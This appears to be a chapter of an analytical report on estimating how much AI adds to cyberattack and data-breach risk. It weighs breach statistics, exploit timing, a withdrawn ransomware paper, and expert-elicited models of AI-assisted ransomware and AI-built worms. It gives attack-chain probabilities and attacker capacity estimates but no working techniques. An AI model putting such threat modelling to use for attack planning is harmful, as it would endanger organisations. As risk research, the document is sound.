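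A flat share is weaker evidence than it looks, though. In the example above, 16 per cent of the total means 19 phishing breaches in one version of the second year and 10 in the other, compared with 16 in the first year. The flat share therefore fits either a 16 per cent rise in phishing breaches or a 35 per cent fall. It does make a very large effect unlikely. If AI had doubled the number of phishing breaches in a year and nothing else had changed, the share would have risen from 16 to 28 per cent. Other kinds of breach would have had to grow just as fast to keep the share flat.

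Better defences could also hide AI's effect. If AI made phishing emails more convincing while more companies introduced a second login check, the number of phishing breaches might stay roughly the same. AI would still have added to the risk, because without it the number would have fallen.

Deception may also have moved to other channels. In Mandiant's investigations, email phishing fell steadily from 22 per cent of identified first steps in 2022 to 14 per cent in 2024 and 6 per cent in 2025. But voice phishing made up another 11 per cent in 2025, bringing the total for the two to 17 per cent. Mandiant had just refined its categories to separate live conversations from one-way messages, so some of the drop in email phishing from 2024 to 2025 may be due to relabelling. If AI helps criminals hold convincing phone calls, that effect would not appear in the email figures.

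In Verizon's data on simulated attacks, the median campaign by text message or voice fooled about 2 per cent of its targets, compared with 1.4 per cent for email. This difference might explain why criminals would prefer the phone, but the phone figure comes from only 35 campaigns, while the email figure comes from more than 8,000.

The largest gap in these statistics is fraud against individuals. Verizon leaves out attacks on people unless an organisation also suffered a loss of security. If a scammer uses AI to talk a pensioner into transferring her savings, Verizon does not count the case. In the Coinbase case, the theft of customer records counts as a breach, but customers' later losses to callers posing as the company do not count as further breaches. AI could therefore be doing a lot of harm through deception without changing the share of organisations' breaches that involve phishing.

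Mandiant's judgement that 2025 was not the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI is consistent with all this. It is a judgement about causes by people who investigated the cases, not a measurement. Investigators can often tell which flaw an attacker used, but usually not whether the attacker would have finished the attack code, or had time for that victim, without AI. Exploits have been the most common first step in Mandiant's cases for six years, so they took the lead well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

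### Time to exploitation

How quickly attackers exploit new flaws is a more direct place to look for AI's effect, because writing attack code is skilled work that models can now do. Mandiant reports that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, exploitation began before the fix was released.

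Most of this fall came too early for AI to explain it. The average had already dropped by 64 days by 2024, when leading models still did badly on hacking tests, and it dropped by only about 6 more in 2025. The average falls if attackers find more zero-days or turn published fixes into attacks faster. It also falls if zero-days go unnoticed for longer before the vendor releases a fix, even if attackers are no faster than before.

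StackHawk (2026), a software security company, points out that the average time to first attack is also too low for recent years, because it leaves out flaws that will not be attacked until years from now. Using a different dataset, StackHawk gives a figure of minus 23 hours for the part of 2026 then available. It argues that this bias can pull the average towards zero but not below it.

Missing data can turn a positive average time from disclosure to exploitation negative, provided attackers exploit some flaws before disclosure. Suppose they exploit four flaws 20 days before disclosure, five flaws 5 days after it and one flaw 400 days after it. The average is 34.5 days, but anyone who calculates it within a year of disclosure will miss the last flaw and get about minus 6 days.

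A fairer measure would be the share of all newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploit within, say, 30 days, counting only flaws at least 30 days old so that attackers have had the same amount of time to exploit each one. StackHawk cites a similar Google analysis, in which attackers exploited 12 per cent of already disclosed flaws within a day of the fix, 29 per cent within a week and 56 per cent within a month. These are presumably shares of the flaws that were eventually exploited, since most flaws never are. Calculating these percentages in the same way for 2024, 2025 and 2026 would show whether attackers are really getting faster.

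Counts of exploited zero-days don't show a surge up to the end of 2025. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. The rise from 78 to 90 is within the range expected by chance. Google's researchers can count only the zero-days that somebody detected, and their count doesn't measure the number of victims.

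The first known case of an attacker using an AI-developed zero-day exploit came in May 2026, according to a statement by Google's threat intelligence group quoted in Backlist's *Google reports first AI-developed zero-day exploit seen in the wild* (2026). Google's researchers found the exploit before a planned mass attack and may have prevented it. If this was the first case, such exploits did not contribute to the rise in Verizon's data, which stops in October 2025. There may have been earlier cases, because attack code doesn't necessarily show who or what wrote it.

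Ransom payments did not surge either. The median payment in Verizon's data fell from $150,000 to $139,875 in 2025, and the share of victims who refused to pay rose from 65 to 69 per cent. On this evidence, AI had not made ransomware more profitable per victim by late 2025. However, payments are only part of the harm, and criminals who earn less from each victim have a reason to attack more victims, which AI would make easier.

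### Comparing routes that AI should and shouldn't affect

AI should affect some causes of breaches much more than others. It can help an attacker to exploit a flaw, but it has little to do with a clerk who puts a letter in the wrong envelope or a manager who leaves a laptop on a train. If better detection or new reporting rules raise the count of every kind of breach, the mistakes should rise as well, and an analyst can use them to correct for it:

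relative change = (exploitation after ÷ exploitation before) ÷ (mistakes after ÷ mistakes before)

A result of 1 means that exploitation grew no faster than the mistakes did.

Applying this to the published shares gives a relative change of about 2.6 for exploitation, which is almost certainly wrong. With errors and misuse back in the total, exploitation rose from roughly 16 to 28 per cent of all Verizon's breaches, while errors fell from 12 to 8 per cent. But the same calculation gives 1.7 for phishing, whose share hardly changed. More likely, bulk collection added thousands of attacks by outsiders but no errors such as misdirected letters. Verizon also reports that errors caused breaches slightly more often than the year before, which is consistent with their falling share if the number of errors rose a little while the total number of breaches rose a lot.

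Counts of confirmed breaches from lost devices are even less reliable. In the previous edition, 82 per cent of incidents involving lost or stolen equipment counted as confirmed breaches, but in the 2026 edition only 17 per cent did. Verizon suggests that victims may have been unable to confirm whether anyone had looked at the data. An analyst who used confirmed breaches from lost laptops as the comparison would be measuring the change in how many incidents were confirmed, rather than the effect of AI.

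A sound version of the study would follow a fixed group of organisations, including those with no breaches, and use the same definitions throughout. Suppose that, among 10,000 organisations, exploitation breaches rise from 140 in the first period to 252 in the second, while breaches from misdelivery and lost devices rise from 40 to 48. (The first-period figures match the annual rates assumed earlier for exploitation and staff error.) Exploitation has grown by a factor of 1.8 and the mistakes by a factor of 1.2, so the relative change is 1.8/1.2 = 1.5.

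Even with 10,000 organisations, chance alone gives that result a 95 per cent interval of about 0.9 to 2.4, which includes no change. The interval is wide mainly because there are so few mistakes. With 40,000 organisations and the same rates, it would narrow to about 1.2 to 1.9. Insurers are well placed to do this because they have records of policies as well as claims, but they would need to follow the same policyholders and allow for changes in deductibles.

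To read the 1.5 as the effect of AI, an analyst has to assume several things:

- AI hardly affects the mistakes. This is reasonable for paper letters and lost laptops. It is less safe for email, which AI assistants now help to write and send, and misconfiguration would be a poor choice because AI can both cause exposed data stores and find them.
- Detection and reporting changed by the same proportion for both kinds of breach.
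- Without AI, exploitation and mistakes would have grown at the same rate. The patching figures suggest that they would not have.
- Attackers did not simply switch routes. If they gave up stolen passwords for software flaws, exploitation would rise without any increase in the total.

Adding up all the routes that attackers use and comparing the total with the mistakes would address the last problem. Comparing two kinds of flaw would help with the third. Some flaws already have working attack code online, so AI has little to add. Others have a published fix but no public attack code, and AI could save an attacker days of skilled work on these. Slow patching should increase break-ins through both kinds. If break-ins through the second kind grew much faster, after adjusting for how many machines had each kind, AI would be a more convincing explanation.

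Timing can provide further evidence. An interrupted time series looks for a break in a trend at a known date:

log(breach rate in month *t*) = *a* + *bt* + *c* × after + *d* × months since

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* the existing trend. "After" is 0 before the chosen date and 1 from then on, so *c* measures a sudden jump. "Months since" is 0 until the date and then counts up, so *d* measures a change in slope. This method works well for a policy that starts on one day but not for AI, because models improve every few months and criminals take time to adopt them. The date Mythos Preview was announced would be a poor choice, because the public could not use the model. The date when anyone can download an equally capable model would be better.

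Attacks also come in bursts. If a gang happens to use one flaw against 300 companies in the month after a model's release, the method will show a large jump. Counting campaigns as well as victims would show whether the jump depends on a single gang. Monthly totals from ransomware gangs' own websites are public, but Verizon's analysts warn that gangs repost old breaches and invent new ones.

Verizon's next report, due in 2027, should be the first to cover a period when the much stronger models of 2026 were available. If it shows a further rise in exploitation, researchers would still need to make this kind of comparison before attributing the rise to AI.

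### The claim that AI drives 80 per cent of ransomware

Some publications report the share of attacks that use AI without making the comparison. The best-known example is *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from MIT's Sloan business school with two co-authors from the company Safe Security. It attributed 80.83 per cent of ransomware attacks to "AI-enabled" attackers. In its summary, this became a claim that AI drives 80 per cent of ransomware attacks.

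Siegel and colleagues labelled eight gangs as users of AI and counted every attack recorded for them, which came to 2,272 of 2,811 attacks. LockBit had the most, with 815. The researchers did not examine whether each attack involved AI, so the total includes any attacks that the gangs carried out the same way they had for years.

The second number looks like a total for all ransomware attacks, but it equals the 2024 total for just ten gangs in a later table. Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199, make up the difference between the first number and the second. The table's title describes all ten gangs as "AI associated", so by that label the paper could have reported 100 per cent. The calculation leaves out the thousands of attacks by other gangs, if any were in the original records.

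The evidence for the labels was also weak. For Akira, which had 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025. That is a prediction, not evidence about 2024. The paper also lists the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks as examples of AI-powered attacks, though both spread by ordinary programmed rules.

TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after security researchers including Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins ridiculed it. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that critics objected that nobody could tell how the authors had established that AI was involved, and that the school gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

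The same year of attacks can give very different shares, depending on how the attacks are labelled and counted. If the eight gangs had used AI in one attack out of 20 (an invented figure), counting only those attacks would reduce the share from 81 per cent to 4. If the ten gangs were also responsible for only half of all ransomware attacks, and nobody else used AI, the share of all ransomware attacks would be 2 per cent.

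Other figures for AI's share of attacks differ for the same reason:

| What counts | Source | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack by a gang thought to use AI | Siegel and colleagues, withdrawn | 81% of the ransomware attacks counted |
| A breach in which the attacker used AI | IBM | One in four malicious breaches |
| A breach that was the direct result of AI | Mandiant | No percentage, but not typical of 2025 |

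Only the last row comes close to measuring marginal risk, and even it is too narrow. Suppose AI saves a criminal enough time to attack twice as many companies, and he gets into each one with a weak password. An investigator would attribute every breach to the password, but half of the breaches would not have happened without AI.

The withdrawn paper also attributes to AI a rise in phishing that merely followed ChatGPT's launch, a kind of error found in many before-and-after claims. Siegel and colleagues write that AI-generated phishing emails have increased by over 1,000 per cent since 2022, but the press release they cite gives a 1,265 per cent increase in phishing emails of every kind since the launch of ChatGPT.

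## Risk models and expert estimates

Researchers cannot yet use breach statistics to separate AI's effect from everything else that changes from year to year. Some therefore split an attack into steps, put a number on each, ask experts how AI would change those numbers, and combine them into an overall estimate. In work led by the research organisation SaferAI, Murray and colleagues did this for nine kinds of cyberattack.

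### The SaferAI method

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Murray and colleagues grade attackers on RAND's operational capacity (OC) scale, which runs from OC1, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, to OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. They chose only common, realistic attacks where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so an average of the nine scenarios would probably overstate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.

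The risk models split each scenario into the four factors of the marginal-risk formula, then break down the probability of success by ATT&CK tactic. The attacker must achieve every tactic included, so the models leave out any tactic whose failure would not stop the attack. The baseline values come from police reports, security companies and past cases, and a cybersecurity expert reviews them.

The link to AI is a "key risk indicator", something measurable that gives indirect evidence of a risk. Murray and colleagues considered 24 benchmarks and rejected most, often because the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or had an AI mark the answers. They kept Cybench and BountyBench, ranked the tasks in each by difficulty, and described an AI system by the hardest task it could solve.

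That description can be crude. The best system on BountyBench at the time, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, solved five of the 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, even though it had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones.

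Experts then estimate how each level of AI ability would affect an attacker's chances. For example, they estimate how likely the attacker is to get into the network with an AI that can solve a given task and all the easier ones. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. In this study they answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop, and answered again. This is a form of Delphi study, a long-established way of collecting expert judgements.

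Nine of the 43 experts whom the researchers approached took part. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each had to make 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, so the researchers used human experts for only one scenario. They also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make estimates for all nine scenarios while playing five kinds of security specialist. For the other eight scenarios, the only estimates of AI's effect are Claude's. One human expert checked Claude's answers for implausible values.

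The last step combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities affect the probabilities of others. The benchmark level, *B*, affects every step of the attack:

P(success) = P(step 1 | *B*) × P(step 2 | step 1, *B*) × P(step 3 | step 2, *B*) × …

The vertical bar means "given". In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values to get a year's expected harm. It repeats this many times to produce a range of results instead of a single figure.

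### Ransomware at a medium-sized company

The human experts' scenario resembles the case of the hypothetical insurer with an unpatched server. The target has 75 to 250 staff and revenue of $10 million to $50 million. About ten attackers with around $1 million use a larger gang's ransomware and share the proceeds with that gang. They get in through a known flaw in internet-facing software, copy data, encrypt the company's files and seek a ransom of about $100,000. A successful attack counts as a data breach because the attackers steal data as well as encrypting it.

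Nobody publishes the number of such crews. Murray and colleagues start with LockBit, a ransomware gang that had 193 affiliates at its peak, and assume about 700 affiliates across the main gangs. They assume that 200 of these are crews of ten, and that 40 per cent of the crews attack companies of this size. They then multiply by the published shares of attacks that combine encryption with data theft (40 per cent) and that begin with a software flaw (29 per cent). This leaves about ten crews, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

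| Factor | Baseline | What the experts expected from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crews | 10 (range 1 to 40) | Some newcomers, though gaining a gang's trust is harder than the technical work |
| Attempts per crew per year | 200 (range 75 to 500) | Faster technical work, but more attacks attract more attention |
| Getting in | 60% | Little change at first, then possibly close to 100% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | A steady rise, mainly for weaker crews |
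| Obtaining administrator rights | 70% | A slight rise, with wide disagreement |
| Moving through the network | 65% | Wide disagreement |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | Little change at first, then close to 100% according to some |
| Getting paid | About 30% | Strong disagreement over whether skill at coding carries over to negotiation |

With the most likely values, ten crews make 2,000 attempts a year in total. The probabilities of success at the five technical steps multiply to 10.9 per cent, which gives 218 successful attacks and about 66 ransom payments. The calculation leaves out the steps that nearly always succeed.

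The most likely values understate the average, because the ranges extend much further above them than below. For quantities such as the number of crews, the method uses a PERT distribution, whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If 1 and 40 were the absolute limits, the average number of crews would be 13.5. The same calculation gives an average of 229 attempts per crew, so the total would be about 3,100 attempts, compared with 2,000 using the most likely values.

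Turning attacks into dollars takes a figure for harm. Suppose that each successful attack costs the victim $500,000, plus $100,000 if it pays the ransom. The $500,000 is invented, but it lies between the median for companies of this size in Verizon's insurance claims and the average for all companies. The second column below takes the experts' most pessimistic view of two steps, and the third adds an invented 50 per cent increase in both crews and attempts per crew:

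| | Baseline | Getting in and encrypting always succeed | Also 50% more crews and attempts per crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| Successful attacks | 218 | 455 | 1,024 |
| Annual harm | $116 million | $241 million | $543 million |
| Marginal risk | – | $125 million | $427 million |

The uncertainty in the baseline is larger than any of these differences. One crew making 75 attempts would cause about $4 million of harm a year, and 40 crews making 500 attempts each would cause about $1.2 billion. The number of crews and the number of attempts per crew are unlikely to both be at the same extreme, but this wide range makes a ratio of risk with AI to risk without it easier to defend than a dollar figure. Murray and colleagues mostly compare their results as ratios and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

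Even if AI made every technical step certain to succeed, it could multiply the number of successful attacks by only about nine. A larger increase would require AI to add crews or attempts.

The human experts expected much larger increases in total harm than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Claude's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of crews were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. If two factors are each 70 per cent lower, their product is 91 per cent lower, which is enough to explain an elevenfold gap. The choice between asking people and asking Claude therefore affects the estimated harm more than most of the modelling does.

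### Results across the nine scenarios

The other eight scenarios cover invoice fraud through phishing, data theft with bought passwords, theft of passwords for resale, flooding a service until it fails, ransomware at a large company, sabotage of a small and a large electricity network, and espionage by a leading state. Claude's estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 raised risk above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. The estimated risks were considerably higher still with an AI that could do all the benchmark tasks.

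The estimated risk fell in the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware at large companies. Claude's explanation was that the tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. That is possible, but the researchers point to another cause: Claude often gave narrower ranges than the baseline. In the example of the ten crews, if an estimator leaves the most likely value at 10 but narrows the limits from 1 and 40 to 5 and 20, the average drops from 13.5 to 10.8. Doing the same to all four factors would cut the total by almost 60 per cent without changing any most likely value. These two results are therefore poor evidence that AI reduced the risk.

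To see which factors drove the changes, Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, a method of dividing a joint result fairly among its causes. Because the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. If AI doubled the number of attackers, raised their success rate by half and raised the harm by a fifth, the number of attackers would account for 54 per cent of the increase in risk, the success rate for 32 per cent and the harm for 14 per cent.

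No factor was consistently the largest. Attempts per attacker was never the largest, because Claude predicted that fear of the police and a shortage of infrastructure would limit how many attempts each attacker made. Cases from 2026, such as the FortiGate break-ins and the operator with 12 agents, make that prediction doubtful.

The scenario with bought passwords is perhaps the most useful one for data breaches. In it, AI from late 2025 did not raise the attacker's chance of success, but the number of attacks had one of the two largest increases of any scenario. This is consistent with the insurer example, in which a clerk's password is stolen.

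No scenario includes an insider, partly because the scale for grading attackers measures their skill, staff, time and money, and RAND's definition of the lowest grade assumes no existing access to the organisation. The scenarios also omit staff errors, such as the contractor's open data store. Error and privilege misuse together account for about 11 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's data. Adding them would require new scenarios and different indicators, because neither benchmark tests anything that involves staff.

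### A model of AI-built worms

Rare disasters need a different kind of model because too few have occurred to supply a baseline. Halstead and Righetti (2026) study one such disaster, an attack by an AI-enabled worm, in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group. A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself. The model covers only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, so most of the harm it estimates comes from incidents rather than breaches.

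Their two main examples date from 2017. They estimate that WannaCry, which North Korea released, cost about $1 billion, and that NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread much further, cost about $10 billion. Both used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked that April. WannaCry appeared within a month of the leak and NotPetya within three.

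Halstead and Righetti call EternalBlue an "elite exploit", which they define as one that works without the victim clicking on anything, lets the attacker run any code remotely with at least administrator rights, and affects more than ten million systems. They argue that developing such an exploit is the main bottleneck. NSA analysts reportedly spent almost a year on EternalBlue, whereas software for encrypting or wiping files now sells for about $1,000. Many lone hackers released worms between 1998 and 2005, before email filters and automatic updates made this much harder. After 2009, the only major worms in the best available dataset were the two that followed EternalBlue's leak.

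Some evidence suggests that attackers lacked more than the exploit. Anyone could download it, so if nothing else was missing, lone hackers should have used it too. Yet states carried out both of the big attacks, and even North Korea's programmers made serious mistakes, including an accidental off switch that stopped WannaCry after seven hours. Russia may also have had its own exploits and preferred to save them for spying. The rest of the work of building a worm seems hard enough to stop many beginners, at least during the few months before most companies install a fix. An AI that wrote only the exploit would therefore add less risk than one that could also build the worm.

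The model sorts attackers into five classes. For each class, it multiplies the probability that its members could launch such a worm by the probability that at least one of them would want to. If *p* is the result for a class, then:

expected harm = (1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)) × damage per attack

The part of the formula before the damage term is the chance that at least one class attacks, calculated as one would a thief's chance of getting in by at least one of several routes. The formula covers only the first major attack, because that attack might inspire imitators or lead companies to improve their defences.

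Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They invited 33 people. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts replied. In a second round that winter, 13 superforecasters and only 4 experts replied. They chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts.

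Respondents were asked to assume that anyone could download an AI with no safeguards, and that a study had shown it enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. Under those assumptions, expected harm from the first major worm rises in the model by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, without the model, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of yearly harm from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

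The direct estimates imply a surprisingly high baseline. If "tens of billions" means $20 billion, harm without the new ability would be $4 billion to $10 billion a year. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or $1.2 billion a year over 2017 to 2025. Respondents may have been thinking of something worse than either. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of the two could have cost around $100 billion. A 5 per cent yearly chance of that, which nine years of records cannot rule out, would add $5 billion a year to the expected harm.

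The model itself may err in the other direction for large classes of attackers, because it assumes that everyone in a class has the same ability, so either all of them can build the worm or none can. Suppose there are 10,000 moderately skilled hackers, a quarter of them gain the ability, and one in 1,000 of those would use it in a given year. With 2,500 capable hackers, the chance of at least one attack that year is 92 per cent. But if an analyst enters the quarter as a 25 per cent chance that the whole class is capable, the model gives only 25 per cent. Halstead and Righetti now think the model should have had a separate factor for the number of attackers.

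All the answers predate Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach the imagined level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti write that both dates now look conservative. They don't think AI has reached that level yet, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards is available to the public, but they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model of the same quality would reach it.

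### How far to trust the numbers

With only nine experts, one of them can change the result. If eight expect AI to double the risk and the ninth expects it to rise a hundredfold, the average is a 13-fold increase, which none of them expects. Something similar may have happened in the ransomware scenario, where the average increase was higher than three quarters of the simulated results. Some answers also look like mistakes. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same value for every task, from the easiest to the hardest.

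Multiplying the steps also gives the wrong answer if experts forget that each step's probability depends on the step before. Suppose an attacker succeeds at each of five steps 90 per cent of the time against the weak half of companies and 30 per cent of the time against the strong half. The average for each step is 60 per cent, and multiplying five of those gives 8 per cent. The true chance of completing all five steps is 30 per cent, because an attacker who has got past the first step is probably inside a weak company. The right answer for the second step is therefore 75 per cent. Murray and colleagues ask for the probability given success at the previous step, and they draw all the values in one run from the same expert, which keeps an optimist's answers together. But published figures for a single step, which supply much of the baseline, may not account for success at the previous step.

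The benchmarks are a weaker part of the method. Neither measures deception, so the phishing scenario, which had the largest increase, depends on scores for hacking puzzles and software flaws. Several experts also doubted that such scores are much use for judging ransom negotiations. Benchmarks can also become too easy. The top level in the risk model is an AI that can do nearly all the tasks, and the AI models that broke into AISI's Zero Energy network are presumably at or near that level. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks that were far from solved at the time and expect to replace them, but each replacement means asking the experts again.

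They respond to the complaint about poor baseline data with wide ranges and expert review, which show the uncertainty but don't reduce it. A single assumption can change the results a great deal. They assumed that 40 per cent of ransomware attacks combine encryption with data theft, but other sources they cite find data theft in 83 to 96 per cent of cases, some of which may involve no encryption. Using 90 per cent instead would raise the estimated number of crews from ten to 21 and double the baseline harm. Insurance claims could improve the figures for harm, but not the number of crews.

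Neither model accounts for how profit affects the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues note that a higher success rate may draw more people into a type of attack, but each expert has to account for this in their own estimate of the number of crews. If AI doubled the success rate and the higher earnings then doubled the number of crews, successful attacks would quadruple. An expert who considered the two factors separately might report only the doubled success rate.

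Both models also leave out defenders' use of AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster, which seems more plausible for a company with 100 staff than for a large cloud provider. Halstead and Righetti consider the balance between attack and defence too uncertain to model, and their formula assumes that defenders gain nothing. The SaferAI model also assumes that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the probability of getting such access as a multiplier once safeguards become harder to evade. These omissions all raise the estimates, so the results are closer to a pessimistic scenario than to a forecast.

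In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe a rival method by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), which places likelihood and severity in broad bands covering orders of magnitude. This avoids false precision but is poorly suited to measuring marginal risk. If each band covers a factor of ten, a risk that doubles will stay in the same band about 70 per cent of the time.

### The case for publishing uncertain numbers

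Halstead and Righetti accept that people may put too much weight on a number. Their answer is that the alternative is intuition, which is just as open to bias and harder to check. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may disagree by a factor of 100 without noticing, whereas numbers show where they differ. Their own survey is a good example. Each figure below is the median estimate of the probability that at least one member of a class would launch a data-damaging worm within a year if able to:

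| Class of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Group of ten experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State team of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State team of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

All three agree about lone hackers but disagree about organised groups. Halstead and Righetti give criminal gangs a low figure because a worm that spreads everywhere attracts the police and may infect computers in the country that shelters the gang. In 2008, a Ukrainian group built a network of about ten million infected machines with the Conficker worm but hardly used the network because it had drawn too much attention. The experts and superforecasters evidently found such reasons less convincing. Research into how gangs make decisions might settle this disagreement, but more tests of AI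 models would not.

Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much harm and the yearly totals do not change, somebody has to find out why. Their ransomware scenario would be hard to test in this way unless AI's effect were very large. The scenario starts with about 218 successful attacks a year. They also cite a count of about 2,500 ransomware attacks in the first quarter of 2025, which suggests a yearly total of around 10,000. Doubling the attacks in the scenario would raise that total by 2 per cent, which nobody would notice. A tenfold increase would raise it by about 20 per cent, which might be visible if the count used the same definition every year.

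## A worked estimate against the baseline of breaches

The scenario models leave out insiders and staff errors, so they can't show how the risk that AI adds compares with the risk from an organisation's own people. A cruder calculation can cover every route to a breach. Suppose a group of organisations has 100 breaches a year. Numbers in italics below are assumptions, and the rest are published figures or calculated from the other numbers.

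If each organisation has a 5 per cent chance of a breach each year, the group has about 2,000 members. That rate is plausible. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), based on publicly reported incidents, gives a typical firm a 9.3 per cent chance of at least one incident in the next year, up from 2.5 per cent in 2008. Some of those incidents exposed no data, so the rate for breaches should be lower.

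In Verizon's data, insiders cause 12 of every 100 breaches, including 3.4 through privilege misuse. Outsiders cause the other 88, and Verizon's percentages for the first step of a breach divide these by route. Attackers already had some AI in the year these figures cover, so the calculation estimates what the models of late 2026 add beyond the AI of 2025.

For each route, a multiplier expresses how many breaches there would be with the newer AI for each one without it:

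| How the breach begins | Breaches without the newer AI | Multiplier: low, central, high | Added: low | Added: central | Added: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 27.3 | *1.05*, *1.5*, *3* | 1.4 | 13.7 | 54.6 |
| Phishing | 14.1 | *1*, *1.1*, *1.8* | 0 | 1.4 | 11.3 |
| Credential abuse | 11.4 | *1*, *1.15*, *1.5* | 0 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Pretexting | 5.3 | *1*, *1.25*, *2* | 0 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
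| Other or unknown | 29.9 | *1*, *1.15*, *1.5* | 0 | 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Staff error | 8.6 | *1*, *1.05*, *1.2* | 0 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Privilege misuse | 3.4 | *1*, *1.05*, *1.3* | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 100 | | 1.4 | 23.2 | 94.6 |

Each multiplier covers the whole attack, including anything AI does after the first step. The multipliers are all judgements, and someone else could defend different ones.

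### Reasons for the multipliers

The multiplier for exploitation has the widest range because the evidence on it conflicts most. The low figure fits the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, in which chatbots made no significant difference to most completion rates. It also fits the fact that attackers already have working code for many old flaws.

The central figure rests on the assumption that AI adds nothing to half of exploitation breaches, because working exploit code is already in circulation, and doubles the other half. The doubling is based on how quickly organisations patch. Verizon found that 60 to 70 per cent of known exploited flaws were still open a week after detection, regardless of the year or the organisation's maturity. In 2025, 35 per cent were still open after four weeks. An attacker who has a working exploit after one week instead of four therefore finds nearly twice as many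 machines open.

The high figure assumes that AI also lets attackers work on many more victims at once. The agents that Sperisen and colleagues tested in April 2026 solved challenges that almost all the volunteers had failed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that recent gains are not limited to one family of models. If so, one company withholding a model gives only limited protection.

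The phishing estimate starts from the larger of the two email experiments, in which personalised emails got 2.6 times as many clicks as generic ones. If *one campaign in ten* switches from generic to personalised emails, total clicks rise by 16 per cent. Some of the extra victims will have a second login check, which lowers the multiplier to about 1.1. If *half* of all campaigns switch and all the extra victims' passwords work, the multiplier is 1.8. The low figure is 1 because phishing's share of breaches has stayed flat, even though phishing is popular among attackers who use AI.

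The email experiments did not test live conversation, so the figures for pretexting are closer to guesses. They are higher than the phishing figures because a phone call takes up more of a criminal's time than an email does, and because deepfake impersonation was among the most common AI-driven attacks in IBM's study.

Stolen passwords are cheap and work without AI. Verizon found that criminals who sell access to company networks typically asked about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. At those prices, buyers are probably limited more by their time than by the supply of passwords. AI saves them time, which is the only reason to put credential abuse above 1.

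Nobody can give good reasons for any particular multiplier on breaches of unknown origin, but leaving it at 1 would assume that AI has no effect on almost a third of the total. The central figure uses a rise about half the average for the four named outside routes.

The two internal multipliers are small. AI gives careless staff new places to leak data. Verizon found that at the average company more than 15 per cent of users had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers, and these extensions often collect what the user is viewing. But few of these leaks become confirmed disclosures. AI also adds little to insider misuse, because insiders already have the access they misuse and outsiders recruit few of them.

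### AI's added breaches and insider breaches

A 12.5 per cent rise in exploitation adds 3.4 breaches, as many as all privilege misuse causes. Under the central multiplier, AI adds 13.7 exploitation breaches, more than the 12 that insiders cause through malice, convenience and error combined. Even under the low estimate, AI adds 1.4, about as many as insiders cause by misusing their access for money, revenge or any other motive except convenience.

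These comparisons depend on how many insider cases go unnoticed. If the true number of misuse breaches were three times the recorded number, exploitation would have to rise by 37 per cent to match it, which is still below the central estimate.

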